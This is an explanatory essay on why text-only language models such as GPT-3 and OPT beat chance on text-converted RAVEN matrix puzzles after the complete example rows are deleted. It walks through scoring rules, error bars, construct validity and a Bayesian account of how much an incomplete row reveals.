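# Why text-only language models beat chance on visual puzzles with no complete examples

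## The puzzle and how a text-only model takes it

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal reasoning test that John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in Britain in 1936. Each item shows a pattern of geometric figures with one piece missing, and the test taker picks the missing piece from a set of options. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. More recently, machine learning researchers have generated thousands of such puzzles to test AI systems.

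Most of those systems worked from images. *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Hu, Storks and colleagues, 2023) instead described the figures in numbers and gave the descriptions to text-only models, which receive a written puzzle and no picture. The largest of them, OpenAI's GPT-3, chose the right answer on 77.2% of the puzzles with the simplest layout. On most layouts it also beat random guessing after the researchers had deleted every row that shows how the pattern works. The test's design means this shouldn't be possible, so it's not obvious what the model's score on the whole puzzle measures.

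### A grid with a gap

*Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) describes the usual research format as eight figures in a three-by-three grid, with the bottom-right place empty, and a separate set of answer figures. The first two rows are complete, so each serves as an example of the rule. A solver looks for a rule that holds in both complete rows and applies it to the third.

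Suppose the figures in the first row have 4, 6 and 5 sides, those in the second have 6, 5 and 4, and the first two in the third have 5 and 4. Each complete row has one square, one pentagon and one hexagon, so the missing figure is a hexagon. The third row alone would suggest that the number of sides falls by one each time, which would make the answer a triangle, but the first row doesn't follow that pattern.

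The test is appealing partly because people supposedly need to know very little to take it. Hu and colleagues go as far as saying that the puzzles should be "impossible to solve without the first two rows". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) defines fluid intelligence partly by its independence from prior knowledge, and treats Raven's matrices as the standard measure of it.

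Psychologists who test people are less sure. In *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026) pooled scores on the children's version from 1,752 pupils in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna. By the existing Indian norms, which came from 338 private-school children, 78.5% of these pupils scored in the bottom tenth. The gap could have many causes, including income and practice with tests, so it doesn't identify any particular knowledge that the pupils lacked.

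*Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* (Gonthier, 2022) comes closer to explaining the mechanism by going through the solution step by step. Many items make more sense to someone who scans from left to right. People keep track of the figures by name, which is harder in a language with no word for "triangle". Rules of addition and subtraction require a number system. So "minimal prior knowledge" means less than, say, a vocabulary test needs, and the knowledge still required is mostly about order, names and small numbers. The text used to train language models contains an enormous amount of all three.

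### What varies in RAVEN

Hu and colleagues took their puzzles from RAVEN, a computer-generated dataset that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. It contains 70,000 puzzles, 14,000 of them reserved for testing. Each puzzle has eight options, so the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 12.5%.

The puzzles come in seven layouts. An "item" here means the content of one cell of the big matrix, however many figures it holds. In Center, each item is a single figure. In 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, each item is a small grid of several figures. The other four layouts combine two parts: side by side (L-R), one above the other (U-D), one figure inside another (O-IC), or a two-by-two grid inside a larger figure (O-IG).

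Five attributes carry the rules. Type is the shape, size is the diameter, and color is really the darkness of the shading. Layouts with grids add number, the count of figures in an item, and position, the places they occupy. (Figures can also be rotated, but rotation is noise, and Hu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.) Within a row, each attribute follows one of four relations:

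| Relation | What happens along a row | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 6, ? | 6 |
| Progression | The value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, ? | 3 |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 5 | 3, 1, ? | 4 |
| Distribute Three | The same three values appear in every row, in a different order | 4, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 4, ? | 6 |

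RAVEN's relations are much the same as the rules Gonthier lists for Raven's own matrices. RAVEN combines several of them in one puzzle. For example, type may follow Distribute Three while size stays constant and color gets darker, and the right option has to satisfy all the rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give an average of 6.29 rules per puzzle. Some pairings of rule and attribute never occur, such as Arithmetic with type.

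### From figures to numbers

Hu and colleagues converted the puzzles in two steps, which they call naming and decomposition.

Naming replaces each attribute value with a number that preserves the order of the values. A triangle becomes "3", for its three sides. Size becomes a decimal for the diameter, and color becomes a number based on its darkness. For the grids, the researchers wrote the number of figures directly and turned position into an occupancy map, a string of text that marks which places are filled.

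Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, print short prompts that they modelled on this method. In their style, an invented Center puzzle would read:

```
Complete the Raven's progressive matrix:
row 1: (4, 0.5, 10), (6, 0.5, 20), (5, 0.5, 30);
row 2: (6, 0.3, 30), (5, 0.3, 40), (4, 0.3, 50);
row 3: (5, 0.6, 20), (4, 0.6, 30), (
```

Each bracket gives type, size and color, in that order. Type follows Distribute Three, size is constant within a row, and color goes up one step at a time. The factor of ten only helps to tell the attributes apart. The correct option is (6, 0.6, 40).

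Decomposition then splits the puzzle into one prompt per attribute. The color prompt for the same puzzle contains nothing else:

```
row 1: 10, 20, 30;
row 2: 30, 40, 50;
row 3: 20, 30,
```

Items with two parts can also be split by part. Small models gain most from decomposition. On Center, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 77.2% to 80.0%, but it doubled the accuracy of the smallest model in the main comparison, a version of Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters, from 22.2% to 45.6%.

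By this point, the researcher has already solved some of the puzzle. Hu and colleagues concede that decomposition assumes the attributes vary independently, which nobody could infer from a single puzzle, so they also report results with naming alone. But even naming gives the model a good deal of help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) point out that a text version assumes perfect perception, because every value is given with full certainty and someone has already chosen which attributes matter. They removed some of this help by adding irrelevant attributes and making the values uncertain, on puzzles with longer rows and larger numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on the standard text puzzles to 17.0%. Since the harder version changed several things at once, the drop can't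 be attributed to perception alone.

Whether the text puzzle is still the same test is disputed. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that it must be, because fluid intelligence doesn't depend on the medium "by definition", but a definition of the ability can't guarantee that two particular sets of puzzles both draw on it. Their own figures also give some reason for doubt. Nine people averaged 43% on their multiple-choice text matrices, against a published human average of 81.4% on RAVEN's images, while the AI models did better on text than on images. Some of the human gap may reflect harder items, since the text matrices were new puzzles built from characters and strings. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) is more cautious about a similar conversion of Raven's problems into digits, saying that it "(arguably)" preserves their relational demands.

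### One option at a time

A person taking the test looks at all eight options together, but the researchers in the 2023 experiments gave the language models one option at a time. They put each option into the empty place and had the model compute how probable the resulting text was. The option that made the most probable text counted as the model's answer.

In more detail: a language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. Adding up the logarithms of those probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole text. Hu and colleagues divided this by the length:

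score of an option = log-probability of the full text with that option in place ÷ number of tokens in that text

With decomposition, the model scores each attribute's prompt separately and the researchers add the scores.

The eight candidate texts are identical up to the gap, so their log-probabilities differ only because of their endings. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "40" and 0.1 to "30" after "20, 30," the natural logarithms are about −0.5 and −2.3, so an option with color 40 scores higher on that attribute than one with color 30.

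The total log-probability is divided by length because every extra token makes a text less probable. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that raw totals therefore tend to favor short answers. But dividing by length can also favor a longer answer that is less probable. If the shared text has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, a one-token option that adds −0.5 scores −40.5 ÷ 41, or −0.988. A two-token option that adds −0.8 scores −40.8 ÷ 42, or −0.971, and wins despite being the less probable continuation. This should hardly matter for Center puzzles, where every option is three short numbers, but it could matter more for the grid layouts, which have longer descriptions.

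A more serious weakness, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) identifies in all scoring of this type, is that an option can get a high score either because it is the right answer or because it is likely text with or without the question. A known correction is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question, so that the score reflects only what the question adds. The rule in the 2023 experiments has no such term. If a model assigns a high probability to "6, 6, 6" whatever text comes before it, that option's score will be high for reasons unrelated to the puzzle.

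Under the scoring rule, the model sees the options one at a time. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options cannot matter in this setup. The model also cannot compare the options, rule out the implausible ones or notice that seven of the eight share a feature, all of which human test takers can do.

Many later experiments do list the options in the prompt, which changes the results considerably. Hersche and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 56.0% of Center puzzles when it had to pick from a list, and 74.8% when it wrote out the missing values and a program chose the nearest option. They dropped the older method partly because the GPT-3 version that Hu and colleagues used is no longer available, and its successors at the time didn't provide the probabilities the method needs. Accuracies from newer models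 therefore often come from a different procedure, even when the puzzles are the same.

### What a score could be measuring

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and apply it to AI benchmarks. Of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. RAVEN is meant to measure the ability to infer a rule from two examples and apply it to a new case, but a model that gets the answer in some other way earns the same point.

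One way to find out is a partial-input test, which removes something the task is supposed to need and checks whether accuracy falls to chance. (When the missing part is an image, it is called a blind test.) RAVEN had failed a partial-input test before any language model was tested on it. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a "context-blind" model that was trained on the answer panels alone, without the grid, and came close to a perfect score. The correct option was usually the one with the most common attributes, and the model had learned to pick it. Such a regularity, which yields right answers without the intended skill, is called a shortcut. A later version of the dataset, I-RAVEN, corrected the answer sets, each made up of the right option and the wrong ones, called distractors.

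Deleting the complete rows is also a partial-input test. This one-row condition leaves only the incomplete third row and the candidate answers. The language models can't simply use the context-blind model's trick here, because that model was trained on RAVEN and saw all eight options at once, while the language models had no training on the puzzles and scored each option alone. Three explanations for their success remain possible.

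- **A useful prior.** A prior is what a model expects before it sees any example from the puzzle, and training on ordinary text may leave a model expecting numbers to repeat or to move in even steps, as they often do in RAVEN.
- **Regularities in the answer options.** The distractors may tend to make less probable text than the right answer does, so that the right answer wins whether or not the model has the rule.
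- **Information left in the incomplete row.** Two items out of three may already say a lot about the last one, in which case the deletion never removed everything a solver needs.

These explanations can all be true, and they partly depend on each other. A model's tendency to predict repetition helps only if the unfinished row starts with a repeat. Even then, it helps little if several of the wrong options continue the repeat just as well.

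## The experiment that removed the complete rows

Hu and colleagues deleted rows to find out where the models' accuracy came from. A model might work out the rule from the two complete rows. This would be in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without being changed itself. Or it might rely on something it already had. If accuracy depends entirely on the complete rows, it should fall to the chance level of 12.5% without them.

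An experiment that takes out one part and measures how much performance drops is called an ablation. This one had three conditions. With three rows, the model gets the whole puzzle. With two rows, it gets one complete row and the incomplete one. In the one-row condition, the invented Center puzzle from earlier shrinks to this:

```
row 3: (5, 0.6, 20), (4, 0.6, 30), (
```

The model then scores the eight candidate endings by the usual rule. The correct ending is still (6, 0.6, 40), but without the other rows there's no longer any reason to expect the 6.

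### Two kinds of model from 2022

The experiment used a version of GPT-3 named text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained it further on answers written by people and on model outputs that people had rated highly, so its predictions don't come only from training on ordinary text. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it under GPT-3.5, with training data up to June 2021, about two years after RAVEN's release. The text versions of the puzzles were new, as Hu and colleagues point out, but the training data could have included papers describing RAVEN's rules.

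The other models in the experiment were from Meta's OPT family and had no such extra training. The main comparison used three of them, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The results show what language models could do in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024, and Microsoft, whose cloud service the researchers had used, scheduled the model's retirement for that June. The OPT models are public, so anyone can still repeat the half of the experiment that used them.

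### The scores

For each layout, the researchers drew 500 puzzles at random from RAVEN's test set. These are GPT-3's accuracies with naming but no decomposition, starting with the layout that had the highest one-row score:

| Layout | People, whole puzzle | One row | Two rows | Three rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3Grid | 79.6% | 73.0% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| 2x2Grid | 81.8% | 54.0% | 71.0% | 78.0% |
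| Center | 95.6% | 36.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| O-IG | 81.8% | 32.0% | 62.2% | 74.8% |
| O-IC | 86.4% | 19.6% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| L-R | 86.4% | 14.0% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| U-D | 81.8% | 12.4% | 42.0% | 53.6% |
| Unweighted mean | 84.8% | 34.5% | 60.2% | 69.9% |

The human scores come from the 2019 study that introduced RAVEN. Its participants saw pictures of the whole puzzle and had some training on the task first, so their scores don't show how people would do with one row.

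For the OPT models, Hu and colleagues plot only averages over the seven layouts. Average accuracy rose with each added row for every model size, and the larger models gained the most. In many cases, the smaller models also beat chance with no complete row.

### Which scores are better than luck

Suppose GPT-3's choices in the one-row condition had nothing to do with the right answers. It would get 62 or 63 puzzles out of 500 right on average, but the exact number would vary with the batch of puzzles. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions scored right or wrong, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions:

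standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points

A guesser would therefore score between about 9.6% and 15.4% on 95% of batches. L-R (14.0%) and U-D (12.4%) are inside that range, and the other five layouts are well above it. Even O-IC, the lowest of the five at 19.6%, is 4.8 standard errors above chance. A guesser would do that well on fewer than one batch in 100,000, so luck is a very unlikely explanation even with seven layouts tested.

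Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this simple formula gives error bars that are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They also advise treating the parts of a benchmark separately, because questions from different parts aren't draws from the same pool. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples. With the 500 puzzles per layout used here, switching to Wilson makes almost no difference: for L-R, the simple formula gives 11.0% to 17.0% and Wilson gives 11.2% to 17.3%.

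Given those intervals, "at chance" is a loose description. The data rule out a large advantage over chance but not a small, real one, since GPT-3's true one-row accuracy on L-R could be 17%.

Hu and colleagues' table has no error bars, which is normal for the field. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission does little harm here because most of the effects are very large, but it matters more for the claim that larger models do nearly as well with two rows as with three. The claim is true for GPT-3 on 3x3Grid, where the second complete row adds 1.2 points, or six puzzles, which could easily be noise. On L-R, the second complete row adds 16 points, about five standard errors of the difference, so the claim is wrong there, at least without decomposition.

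### How much was there from the start

On average, GPT-3 scored 22.0 points above chance with one row and 57.4 points above chance with three. So it achieved about 38% of its three-row margin over chance without any complete rows, and 83% with one complete row.

The average hides a lot, though:

| Layout | Right answers with one row, out of 500 | Standard errors above chance | Share of the final margin already present |
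|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 184 | 16.4 | 38% |
| 2x2Grid | 270 | 28.1 | 63% |
| 3x3Grid | 365 | 40.9 | 82% |
| L-R | 70 | 1.0 | 4% |
| U-D | 62 | −0.1 | 0% |
| O-IC | 98 | 4.8 | 14% |
| O-IG | 160 | 13.2 | 31% |

Two layouts, 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, account for two thirds of the total one-row margin. Excluding them lowers the average share from 38% to 20%. A high score on 3x3Grid is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-3 used the examples, while almost the whole margin on U-D depends on having the examples.

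The 38% can be read as a fixed part of the final score, with the examples supplying the rest, only if the model kept solving the same puzzles once the examples were added. On Center it solved 184 puzzles with one row and 386 with three. If both conditions used the same 500 puzzles, the number solved in both could be anywhere from 70 to 184. At the low end, adding the examples would have turned 114 of the 184 right answers into wrong ones. Miller recommends comparing results question by question whenever two conditions share their questions. The usual reason is to get narrower error bars, but here the comparison would also show how many of the 184 puzzles the model still solved with three rows.

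### A useful prior

Hu and colleagues suggest that the model "has a useful prior for this problem". They find this surprising because the puzzle is visual, so a text-only model can't have seen it directly in training. They also say the result raises questions about the objectivity of RAVEN, and possibly of other Raven-style tests, since these are supposed to need very little prior knowledge.

If "prior" just means whatever a model expects before seeing an example, then saying the models' prior favored the right answers is close to true by definition. They had no examples and still chose the right option more often than chance, so their expectations must have matched the right answers somehow. But that doesn't explain why they matched. To check whether the wrong options were responsible, Hu and colleagues reran the test on I-RAVEN, the version with corrected answer sets. The models again beat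 chance with no complete row.

The further training of text-davinci-002 can't be the whole explanation, because OPT models without it also beat chance. But it does make the two model families harder to compare. With naming alone and all three rows, the average score rises slowly as OPT models get larger, reaching 50.3% at 30 billion parameters, and then jumps to 69.9% for GPT-3. GPT-3 is larger, but it also had different training data and the further training, so it's unclear how much of the jump comes from size.

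Hu and colleagues' second piece of evidence for their interpretation is that one-row accuracy was higher with decomposition. They take this to mean that decomposition encodes some of the prior knowledge. That's plausible, but decomposition could also raise accuracy by making the text simpler, without adding any knowledge about the puzzle. In the example above, the size prompt becomes "0.6, 0.6," after decomposition, and a weak model may continue that more easily than the same two numbers scattered among others.

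### Why the grids came out easiest

Surprisingly, GPT-3 did best on the two grid layouts, which Hu and colleagues describe as the hardest for people. That description clearly fits only 3x3Grid, since people scored 81.8% on 2x2Grid, the same as on U-D and O-IG. With one row of a 3x3Grid puzzle, the model scored within seven points of people who saw a picture of the entire puzzle.

Part of the explanation may be that the difficulty for people is visual. A 3x3Grid item can contain nine figures, and a person has to count them and keep track of where they are. A text description already provides much of that information. Models also captured the number of figures better than any other attribute in the one-row condition, and only layouts with grids have rules about that number.

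But the smaller models' scores suggest that the text of the 3x3Grid puzzles also contains something that almost any language model can exploit. In the three-row condition with naming alone, GPT-3 and every OPT model scored highest on 3x3Grid. The OPT model with 125 million parameters scored 60.6% on that layout and 22.2% on Center. The one with 30 billion parameters scored about three times as high on Center, at 68.0%, but only 74.8% on 3x3Grid. If 3x3Grid mostly tested the ability to infer a rule, one would expect the smaller model to do much worse on it than the larger one.

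### What deleting rows cannot settle

The ablation shows that GPT-3 could beat chance on five of the seven layouts without a complete row, and that complete rows helped on all seven. It is hard to conclude more than that, for several reasons.

The 12.5% baseline may be wrong, because a language model that doesn't use the puzzle still doesn't guess randomly. Some options make more probable text than others. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) measured how far from chance this can move scores by having models score the answers to multiple-choice tests without the question, after only a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". On two tests with four options each, where random guessing would get 25%, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and 10.6% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

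RAVEN shows a hint of the same problem. With naming alone and all three rows, the smallest OPT model got 7.6% on L-R, more than three standard errors below chance, so something was biasing it towards wrong options. GPT-3 could therefore have made some real use of the incomplete row in scoring 14.0% on L-R, if it would have scored 8% without that row. Likewise, the incomplete row could have contributed very little to its 73.0% on 3x3Grid. A condition with only the options and no rows would help to tell these cases apart, but the experiment didn't have one.

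Deleting rows also removes information besides the rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 12 language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a glowing film review marked negative. Across 26 datasets, performance was only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels. The examples still helped because they showed the format, the range of possible answers and the kind of text to expect. RAVEN's complete rows carry similar information, such as how large the color values get. The 35-point difference between one row and three therefore reflects the effect of everything in the deleted rows, and the rule alone could account for less.

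I wouldn't carry those numbers straight over to RAVEN.

Models already know from training what a negative review is, so the examples hardly need to teach it, but the rule in a RAVEN puzzle changes from one puzzle to the next. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these two cases by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, which a model can only learn from the examples. Performance with arbitrary labels improved with model size and with more examples, while performance with randomly assigned labels stayed flat as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gain most from extra rows, which fits the result for arbitrary labels, so GPT-3 probably did learn something from the rows beyond their format. A direct test would scramble the values in the rows, which would remove the rule but keep the format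 and the range of values.

Deleting rows also complicates the scoring, because the scoring rule divides by the length of the whole text, which becomes much shorter. In an invented example, a grid puzzle has a short option that adds 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 and a long option that adds 24 tokens averaging −0.6.

| | Shared text | Short option's score | Long option's score | Winner |
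|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rows | 300 tokens averaging −0.6 | −186 ÷ 312 = −0.596 | −194.4 ÷ 324 = −0.600 | Short |
| One row | 60 tokens averaging −1.5 | −96 ÷ 72 = −1.333 | −104.4 ÷ 84 = −1.243 | Long |

The model evaluates each of the two endings the same way in both conditions, but the selected ending changes. In the grid layouts, this could raise or lower one-row accuracy, depending on whether the right options tend to be longer than the wrong ones.

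Even the improvement from adding rows doesn't prove that the model inferred the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four language models 100 or 200 labeled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule, and found that the models often predicted new cases accurately while stating the rule wrongly. A typical mistake was to include attributes that had no effect. A model might use a rule that it can't state, so these mistakes don't show that the models had no rule, but accuracy alone can't establish which rule they had.

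Finally, all three conditions include the incomplete row. If a complete row reads 1, 2, 3, the rule could be Progression (a steady rise of 1) or Arithmetic (1 + 2 = 3). An incomplete row that starts with 3, 1 rules out the steady rise and leaves addition, so the answer is 4. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of what GPT-3 had already learned from the effect of the two remaining items.

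## How much an incomplete row already tells a solver

Two items rarely prove which rule a row follows, so a solver usually can't be certain of the third. In that sense, Hu and colleagues are right that the puzzle should be impossible without its complete rows. But the models only had to beat the 12.5% expected by chance, and two items can make one answer much more likely than the rest.

### Weighing the rules

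A solver who doesn't know the rule can still consider every rule that might apply:

probability of an answer = sum over all rules of (probability of the rule given the two visible items × probability of the answer under that rule)

The first factor comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It multiplies how likely each candidate rule was beforehand by the probability that the rule would produce the visible items, then rescales the results to add up to one.

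A toy puzzle shows roughly how much a solver can learn from an incomplete row. Its figures are an original calculation from counting cases, not results from a published experiment. The puzzle has one attribute with values from 1 to 9, and RAVEN's four relations are equally likely. Progression moves by 1 or 2 in either direction, and every valid row within a relation is equally likely. There are 9 valid rows under Constant, 24 under Progression, 72 under Arithmetic and 504 under Distribute Three.

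If the row starts 5, 5, the answer must be 5. Progression has to move, Distribute Three needs three different values, and both 5 + 5 and 5 − 5 fall outside the range. A row that starts 3, 4 is less clear:

| Relation | Rows that start 3, 4 | Probability of the relation after seeing 3, 4 | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 of 9 | 0% | none |
| Progression | 1 of 24 | 60% | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 1 of 72 | 20% | 7 |
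| Distribute Three | 7 of 504 | 20% | any value except 3 and 4 |

The probability of 5 is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/7, or about 63%. The probability of 7 is 23%, and the other five values make up the remaining 14%.

Progression is the stronger candidate because it allows so few rows. Distribute Three also fits 3, 4, but it fits almost everything else too, so the match is only weak evidence for it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this the size principle. Given the numbers 2 and 8, the principle favors "powers of two" over "even numbers".

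Across all rows, a solver that always picks the most probable value is right about 66% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Much simpler solvers also beat guessing. Copying the last value is right 26% of the time, and repeating the last step (counting a repeated value as a step of zero) is right 54% of the time.

A Center puzzle has three attributes. If they vary independently, the ideal solver gets all three values right about 29% of the time. Comparing this with the 12.5% chance level understates the solver's advantage, because 12.5% is for someone who can see eight options. Someone guessing the three values without options would be right about once in 700 tries.

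### Real puzzles

Real items differ from the toy in several ways. Shape never follows Arithmetic, and removing that rule from the toy raises the ideal solver's accuracy from 66% to 71%. But real attributes can take the value zero, so a row that starts 5, 5 might continue with 5 − 5 = 0. Real generators also don't make every row equally likely. For example, the generator that Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) describe in *I-RAVEN-X* picks the step of a Progression first and then the values.

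Layouts with two figures have more attributes to get right. With six independent attributes, the toy solver would get them all right only 8.5% of the time. This fits GPT-3's one-row results, where the three lowest scores were on the three layouts with two single figures.

The answer options matter more than any of this. An I-RAVEN puzzle that Camposampiero and colleagues print has options built from just two values per attribute. Shape is 3 or 7, size is 1 or 2 and color is 5 or 7, and the eight options are the eight possible combinations. A solver therefore never has to come up with a value, only to make three choices between two. If the wrong value in each pair is random, the toy calculation gives:

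| | Naming the value without options | Choosing between two values |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 51% | 93% |
| Distribute Three | 14% | 62% |
| All four relations, equally likely | 66% | 89% |
| Three attributes, all correct | 29% | 70% |
| Guessing on three attributes | 0.1% | 12.5% |

So with options of this type, an ideal solver could answer 70% of the puzzles correctly without seeing a complete row.

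GPT-3's one-row scores come from the original RAVEN, where each of the seven wrong options differs from the right one in a single attribute. If those differences are spread as evenly as possible over the three attributes, the toy solver gets about 53% when it scores each option alone. GPT-3 got 36.8% on Center, so the incomplete row contains more than enough information to account for that score, although this doesn't show that GPT-3 used it.

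Two-value options also explain an odd result from I-RAVEN-X, a harder text version with ten items per row and values up to 1,000. In tests reported by Camposampiero and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3 70B correctly predicted only 0.4% of the values that follow Arithmetic, yet solved 74.2% of the puzzles. Suppose a solver gets every other relation right and every Arithmetic value wrong. Size and color each follow Arithmetic a quarter of the time, and when one does, the solver can pick at random between the two remaining values. It would solve (3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2)² = 76.6% of the puzzles, close to Llama's score. A model can therefore solve most of the puzzles while failing almost completely on one of the four relations.

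Hersche and colleagues took GPT-3's one-row results as proof that 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid need no analogical reasoning, so they tested only Center. That conclusion is too strong for 2x2Grid, where GPT-3 lost 24 points without the complete rows. The toy example suggests that Center may also be partly solvable without analogical reasoning, since a solver with the right expectations can make considerable progress using only the last row.

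### The solver's knowledge has to come from somewhere

The two visible items help the toy solver only because it starts with information about which four relations exist, how large the steps are, what range the values have and how often each relation occurs. If all 729 possible rows were equally likely, every value would have a one-in-nine probability of following 3, 4, and the ideal solver would do no better than guessing.

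*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) makes the same point with the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. The number 16 could be an example of square numbers, powers of two, numbers ending in 6, or just "97 and 16". Infinitely many concepts fit, and the example alone isn't enough to rank them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states more generally that the probability of a hypothesis depends on both how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the observations.

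A useful prior and the information left in the incomplete row are factors in the same formula, and a solver that lacks either can only guess.

Training on text could plausibly provide a suitable prior. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) tested how GPT-3 models treat number sequences. The researchers built the sequences from addition, multiplication and integer division, using only the number 2 and the position in the sequence, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The average probability that the models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest model favored simple sequences more than the smallest did. A repeated value and a steady climb by 1 or 2 are among the simplest sequences here, so the preference fits Constant and Progression well but offers no obvious help with Distribute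 Three.

Some of the preference for simple sequences doesn't come from text. In the same work, untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than expected by chance, though training strengthened the preference. One-row success is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge learned from text, at least for puzzles where repeating a value is enough. Running the one-row condition on an untrained model would be a useful control.

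A prompt as short as one row of a RAVEN puzzle may strengthen the effect. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, on sequences in which each symbol depended either on only the symbol before it or on the previous three. When the context was short, the model's predictions stayed close to the simpler pattern.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

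In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that language models do something like the toy calculation whenever they learn from a prompt. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. To predict the next word well, a model must infer that concept from the text so far, and it must do the same when given a prompt with examples. Their equation for the model's output has the same form as the one above, with "concept" in place of "rule".

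To test the idea, they trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples in the prompt and the length of each example. The effect of length agrees with their mathematical analysis, in which the inputs carry evidence about the concept even apart from their answers. By the same reasoning, the two visible items in the one-row condition are evidence about the rule in a RAVEN puzzle, so models should have some success without complete rows.

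In the experiments, learning from examples failed when the prompts came from five concepts that weren't in the training data. If language models work this way, RAVEN's complete rows help a model select a rule it already knows. Hu and colleagues' contrast between in-context learning and prior knowledge is then a matter of degree, since every condition uses both and only the amount of evidence changes.

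There is good evidence that transformers can approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. Knowing that only two biases were possible should save an ideal predictor 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, equivalent to giving the whole sequence about five times as much probability. The first transformer saved 2.293 bits compared with the second. Unlike GPT-3, however, these networks were trained on exactly the kind of sequence they were tested on. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the correct probabilities for natural-language tasks are unknown, so earlier studies couldn't distinguish real Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb or memorized templates.

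Coin flips avoid this problem because the right probabilities are easy to compute. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every language model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. After a series of flips, the predictions moved towards the coin's true bias. Most of the remaining error came from the models' initial bias rather than faulty updating, though they gave recent flips extra weight. *BayesBench* (2026) also found that models usually update in the right direction, but small models often stay too close to 50% and larger ones often become too confident.

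If this carries over to RAVEN, a model's starting expectations matter most in the one-row condition, because there is so little evidence to correct them. A model could score well there because its expectations happen to match the benchmark, but score badly on other puzzles that need the same reasoning.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian account on the basis of a consistency check. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips, generates some more, and then makes a prediction from the longer list. The generated flips contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. They report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral fail the check in some settings, with predictions drifting as the generated sequences grow longer. The check assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, whereas in a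 RAVEN row the order is part of the rule, so the result has little direct bearing on the one-row condition. It's still a good reason to use the formula as a standard of comparison and not as a description of what happens inside the model.

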